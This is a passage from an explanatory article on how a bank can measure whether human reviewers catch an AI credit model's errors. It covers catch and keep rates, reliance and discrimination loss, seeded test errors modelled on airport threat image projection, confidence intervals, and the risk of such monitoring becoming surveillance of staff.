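$$

The reviewer improves on the model only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *p*(1 − *k*). If the model is right in 95% of cases, she has to catch more than 19% of its errors for every 1% of its correct answers that she wrongly changes. A easily meets this condition. B, who wrongly changes 4%, would have to catch more than 76%.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* uses signal detection theory to describe the same four outcomes for airport security staff. A screener can find a weapon, miss it, stop a harmless bag or let a harmless bag through. The formula for a fraud detector's sensitivity therefore works for reviewers too. A's sensitivity is about 2.6 and B's is zero, because B is equally likely to override right and wrong advice.

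Reviewers can accept most of an AI's correct answers and still miss many of its errors. In the law-school questions that Cohen and colleagues set, people who read a language model's explanation agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong ones. For people who saw only the answer, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. The explanation helped people outperform an AI that was right six times in ten, but at the same two rates, people using a model that is right in 95% of cases would be right only 87% of the time. People would probably argue less with a better model, so the 87% illustrates the risk and is not a forecast. A bank has to combine the two rates using its own model's accuracy.

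Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Eight of the studies reported the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It is 96.05% for A and 96% for B, so it has the same fault as the override rate. Eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagreed with the AI changed to its answer. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right.

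Nine studies used a pair of measures that do. Both need the reviewer's first answer, recorded before she sees the AI's:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

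In Chen, Luo and Sra's experiment with meals for someone with diabetes, these two measures were 42% and 54%. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because someone who already held the AI's view didn't rely on it to reach that view. A bank can calculate them only for files where it asks reviewers for their view before showing them the AI's. For other files, it can use the catch and keep rates.

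The same term can also refer to different measures. Raees and Papangelis describe overreliance as accepting wrong advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only cases where someone gave up a correct first answer. A bank that buys monitoring software should ask which version the software calculates. The bank will also struggle to find a good benchmark rate, because 20 of the 22 studies tested novices.

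### Following the software too often, or on the wrong files

A reviewer can follow the AI too often or too rarely, or follow it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the losses caused by these two kinds of error by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often the reviewer and the AI are each right on each kind of case.

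Suppose a reviewer initially disagrees with the software's recommendation on 100 loans, and the bank later establishes the right answer for each. On 70 ordinary loans, the software was right 56 times and the reviewer 14 times. The other 30 involved a fact the software had no field for, such as a severance agreement, and on those the reviewer was right 24 times and the software 6 times. Her final decisions followed the software on 60 of the ordinary loans and 20 of the others.

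| Who decides the 100 disputed loans | Right |
|---|---|
| Always the software (baseline) | 62 |
| Software on the 70 ordinary files, reviewer on the other 30 (benchmark) | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the software 80 times | 74 |
| The actual reviewer | 62 |

The baseline is the better of always following the software and always following the reviewer, who alone would get 38 cases right. The benchmark is the best result anyone could get by choosing between the two case by case. The actual reviewer gets 18 fewer cases right than the benchmark, and so adds nothing to the software.

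Following the software 80 times instead of 70 explains 6 of the missing 18, because even an ideal decision-maker with that habit would get only 74. The other 12 come from following it on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, where "discrimination" means telling cases apart, not treating people unfairly. They divide each by the gap between baseline and benchmark:

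$$
\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}
$$

*R* is the benchmark, *R*<sub>∅</sub> is the baseline, *R<sup>m</sup>* is the ideal result at the reviewer's rate of following the software, and *B* is her actual result. Her reliance loss is a third and her discrimination loss is two-thirds.

The reviewer follows the software too often, but telling her to be more sceptical could make her results worse. If she rejected its answer on ten more disputed files without choosing them any better, she would get about 59 right instead of 62. She needs help recognising the 30 files where she knows more than the software, for example a mark on files with documents that the model didn't use.

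Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school questions. Nearly all of the loss came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, and people did follow it more often than the ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, and no screen could have made the participants useful. A bank that finds the same for a type of loan would do better to move its reviewers elsewhere.

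The method requires the true answer and the reviewer's first view for every case, and enough similar cases to estimate who tends to be right. Every loan file is unique, so a calculation that treats each one separately assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the outcome in advance. Guo and colleagues checked their results by grouping similar cases, as the example does with its two kinds of file, but choosing the groups also takes judgement.

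### Planting errors in the queue

A bank doesn't know the true answer for most accepted cases, but it can place seeded errors, which are cases with a known mistake, among the real ones.

To make a good seeded error, a bank starts with a closed file on which several experienced analysts independently reached the same answer. It then changes one thing that makes the software's recommendation wrong, such as deleting the applicant's income or adding another person's debts. It runs the real model on the changed file so that the score and screen look authentic. Some changes, such as adding a forged payslip, should lead to wrong approvals. The causes should vary, because people in the FCA's loan trial caught some kinds of error far more often than others. The system must stop the decision from taking effect, so that no money leaves and no refusal reaches a credit agency. Afterwards, the screen shows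 the reviewer that the case was a test and what the error was.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by projecting stored images of guns or bombs onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and recording whether the screeners spot them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulators in many countries require such systems. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Screeners who do better on the projected images also do better on a separate certification test, so the scores are useful for comparing them.

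Some systems instead show a complete image, prepared in advance, of a bag with a weapon in it. Designers can check these images for flaws, but the images work only where the screener can't see that the real bag is different. A bank can similarly either invent a whole file or alter a live one. If the file is invented, a reviewer who phones the customer will discover that no such person exists. If the file is live, the customer has to wait while the reviewer decides the altered version, and someone must make sure that the error is gone before she decides the correct one.

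Test cases change the behaviour they measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which students searched screens of letters for rare targets. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in test cases with known targets, which fits the earlier finding that people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. The more often a kind of target appeared in the test cases, the more students improved at finding it, and they didn't improve at finding kinds that never appeared there. If a bank's test cases contain only payslip errors, its reviewers might therefore get better only at catching payslip errors, while their scores suggest that they have improved in general. Telling students the result of each test case wasn't essential, but the researchers recommend it, particularly after a miss.

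The right number of test cases for a bank is unknown. The first of those experiments used 50 test cases to 250 real ones, and the same ratio would take up a sixth of a reviewer's day. One test case a day among 50 files would take her about eight minutes. But if the model is wrong in one case in 100, she normally sees one error every two days, so even one test a day would triple the number of errors she sees. In a week without tests, she could well catch a smaller share of real errors than her test score suggests.

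### What fifty seeded cases can show

At one test a day, a reviewer sees 50 seeded errors in ten working weeks. If she catches 30, her catch rate is 60%, but chance plays a large part in a sample that small. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

$$
\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}
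$$

With *p̂* = 0.6, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. That excludes reviewer B, who would catch about two of the 50, but it is too wide to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of the errors from one who catches 70%. Ranking reviewers on 50 cases each would therefore mostly reflect luck. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side takes roughly 370 cases, or a year and a half at one per working day.

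Twenty reviewers together see 1,000 test cases in the same ten weeks. If they catch 600, the plausible range for their catch rate is about 57% to 63%. That is narrow enough to compare two versions of a screen if the cases are varied and the bank assigns the versions at random.

The keep rate is harder to measure this way. Keeping 96% of correct recommendations instead of 99% lowers the bank's accuracy by almost as much as A raises it by catching 60% of the errors. Yet in 50 correct cases, it means an average of only two wrong overrides instead of 0.5. Rechecking real overrides is more efficient, because they include every correct recommendation that a reviewer wrongly changed.

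### Time per case and reported workload

The software already records how long each file stays open. A reviewer who approves a 12-page file in six seconds has not read it, so very short times are good evidence of rubber-stamping. Long times are poor evidence of judgement, because the file may have been open while she was on the phone to the customer or at lunch.

Performance can also improve without a change in average time. In the third letter-search experiment, which tracked eye movements, students found 68.0% of the targets without test cases and 75.6% with them. They spent no longer with test cases on screens that had no target and looked at about as many letters, but they looked first at the more promising ones. In the other three experiments, students took longer with test cases, so time sometimes rises with performance. It may be more useful to check whether a reviewer's time varies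 with the file. Someone who spends 40 seconds on every case, whether the margin is €10 or €1,000, is probably not responding to what is in it, though no study here has tested that measure.

NASA-TLX, the questionnaire on how demanding a task feels, can show that one screen tires people more than another, but not whether they judged well. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such self-reports don't necessarily reflect how people rely on AI. A low score may come from a clear layout or from a reviewer who has stopped reading. The score is more informative when combined with the catch rate. If reviewers miss many seeded errors and report a heavy load, the bank should give them fewer or simpler files. If they miss many and report a light load, they may be bored or may trust the software too much, and a shorter queue wouldn't help.

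### Loans that nobody made

A lender finds out whether a reviewer was right only if it makes the loan.

| Recommendation | Reviewer's decision | Does the bank see whether the customer repays? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes, over months or years |
| Refuse | Approve | Yes, over months or years |
| Approve | Refuse | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

A reviewer who refuses every doubtful applicant will have an excellent record, because the bank sees outcomes only for the loans she approves, and those are all safe. The bank can't measure what share of wrong refusals she catches, and Guo and colleagues' method fails for the same cases. Fraud desks have less of a problem, because an honest customer whose payment they block usually complains.

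*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a partial solution to the lack of repayment data on refused applicants, using differences between reviewers. If the bank assigns files at random, each reviewer gets a similar mix of applicants. Suppose one reviewer approves 90% and another 80%. The bank can take the first reviewer's approved loans, remove those the model considers riskiest until 80% of that reviewer's applicants remain, and compare the default rate with the stricter reviewer's. If the stricter reviewer's loans default more often, she is worse than the model at choosing whom to refuse. The comparison still gives no information about applicants whom every reviewer refuses.

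The bank could also approve a few applicants just beyond its limit and record how many default. Suppose it lends €2,000 each to 100 people whose estimated risk is slightly above 22%, and 24 default with half the loan outstanding. It loses €24,000, minus the interest the others pay, and learns only that the true default rate for such people is probably between 17% and 33%. It shouldn't run this test on people who clearly can't afford the loan, because a default harms them too.

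Seeded wrong refusals avoid both the cost and the wait. But the bank should choose refusals where the file contains a clear mistake, not simply those where the customer later repaid. An applicant with a 40% risk of default will probably repay, but refusing her may still be reasonable.

### When reviewers know that the firm is testing them

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport, and the screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some weapons appeared to pass through a shoe, and others lay in plain view where no attacker would put them. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected images, and the researchers think such scores probably overstate how many real weapons screeners would find. Reviewers could recognise a seeded loan by a customer number from an unusual range,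 or by an empty field that real applicants always fill in.

The airport study also suggests a remedy. Screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag, where other objects partly hid it. A bank could likewise put its test errors in full, complicated files and have experienced staff rate a sample for realism. It should still put some in simple files, or reviewers will learn that those are never tests. Even then, it should treat the catch rate as an upper limit on performance on real errors.

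Another objection is that measurement becomes surveillance. Managers could easily use a log of every click, pause and missed test to discipline staff, and a frightened reviewer has a reason to protect herself instead of judging the loan. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, normally has to agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor their performance. Samples of 50 cases are also too small to rank reviewers fairly, so the bank could report results by team, use them to change screens and workloads, and show individual scores only to the reviewer herself.

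But a team average can hide a reviewer who approves almost everything. If nine reviewers catch 65% of seeded errors and the tenth catches 5%, the team's rate is still 59%. A reviewer who catches two of 50 seeded errors has a true rate of at most about 13%. The bank could therefore agree in advance to talk to anyone whose result is that low, and first ask whether their queue left them enough time to read each case.

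Finally, reviewers may override recommendations just to appear to exercise judgement. If a manager sets a target of 4%, a reviewer who used to approve everything can meet it by overriding at random, as reviewer B does, and the bank then makes 360 more errors in every 10,000 decisions. The bank should therefore never set a target for overrides, and should recheck a sample of them to find random ones. Seeded errors can have a similar but milder effect, as reviewers who are looking for tests begin to reject sound recommendations. The students in the letter searches didn't raise more false alarms when test cases were present, but a T is much easier to verify than a customer's income. To discourage such rejections, a bank can also seed files that look odd but have a correct recommendation, so that rejecting everything unusual lowers a reviewer's score. One example is an applicant with two employers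 and genuine payslips from both.
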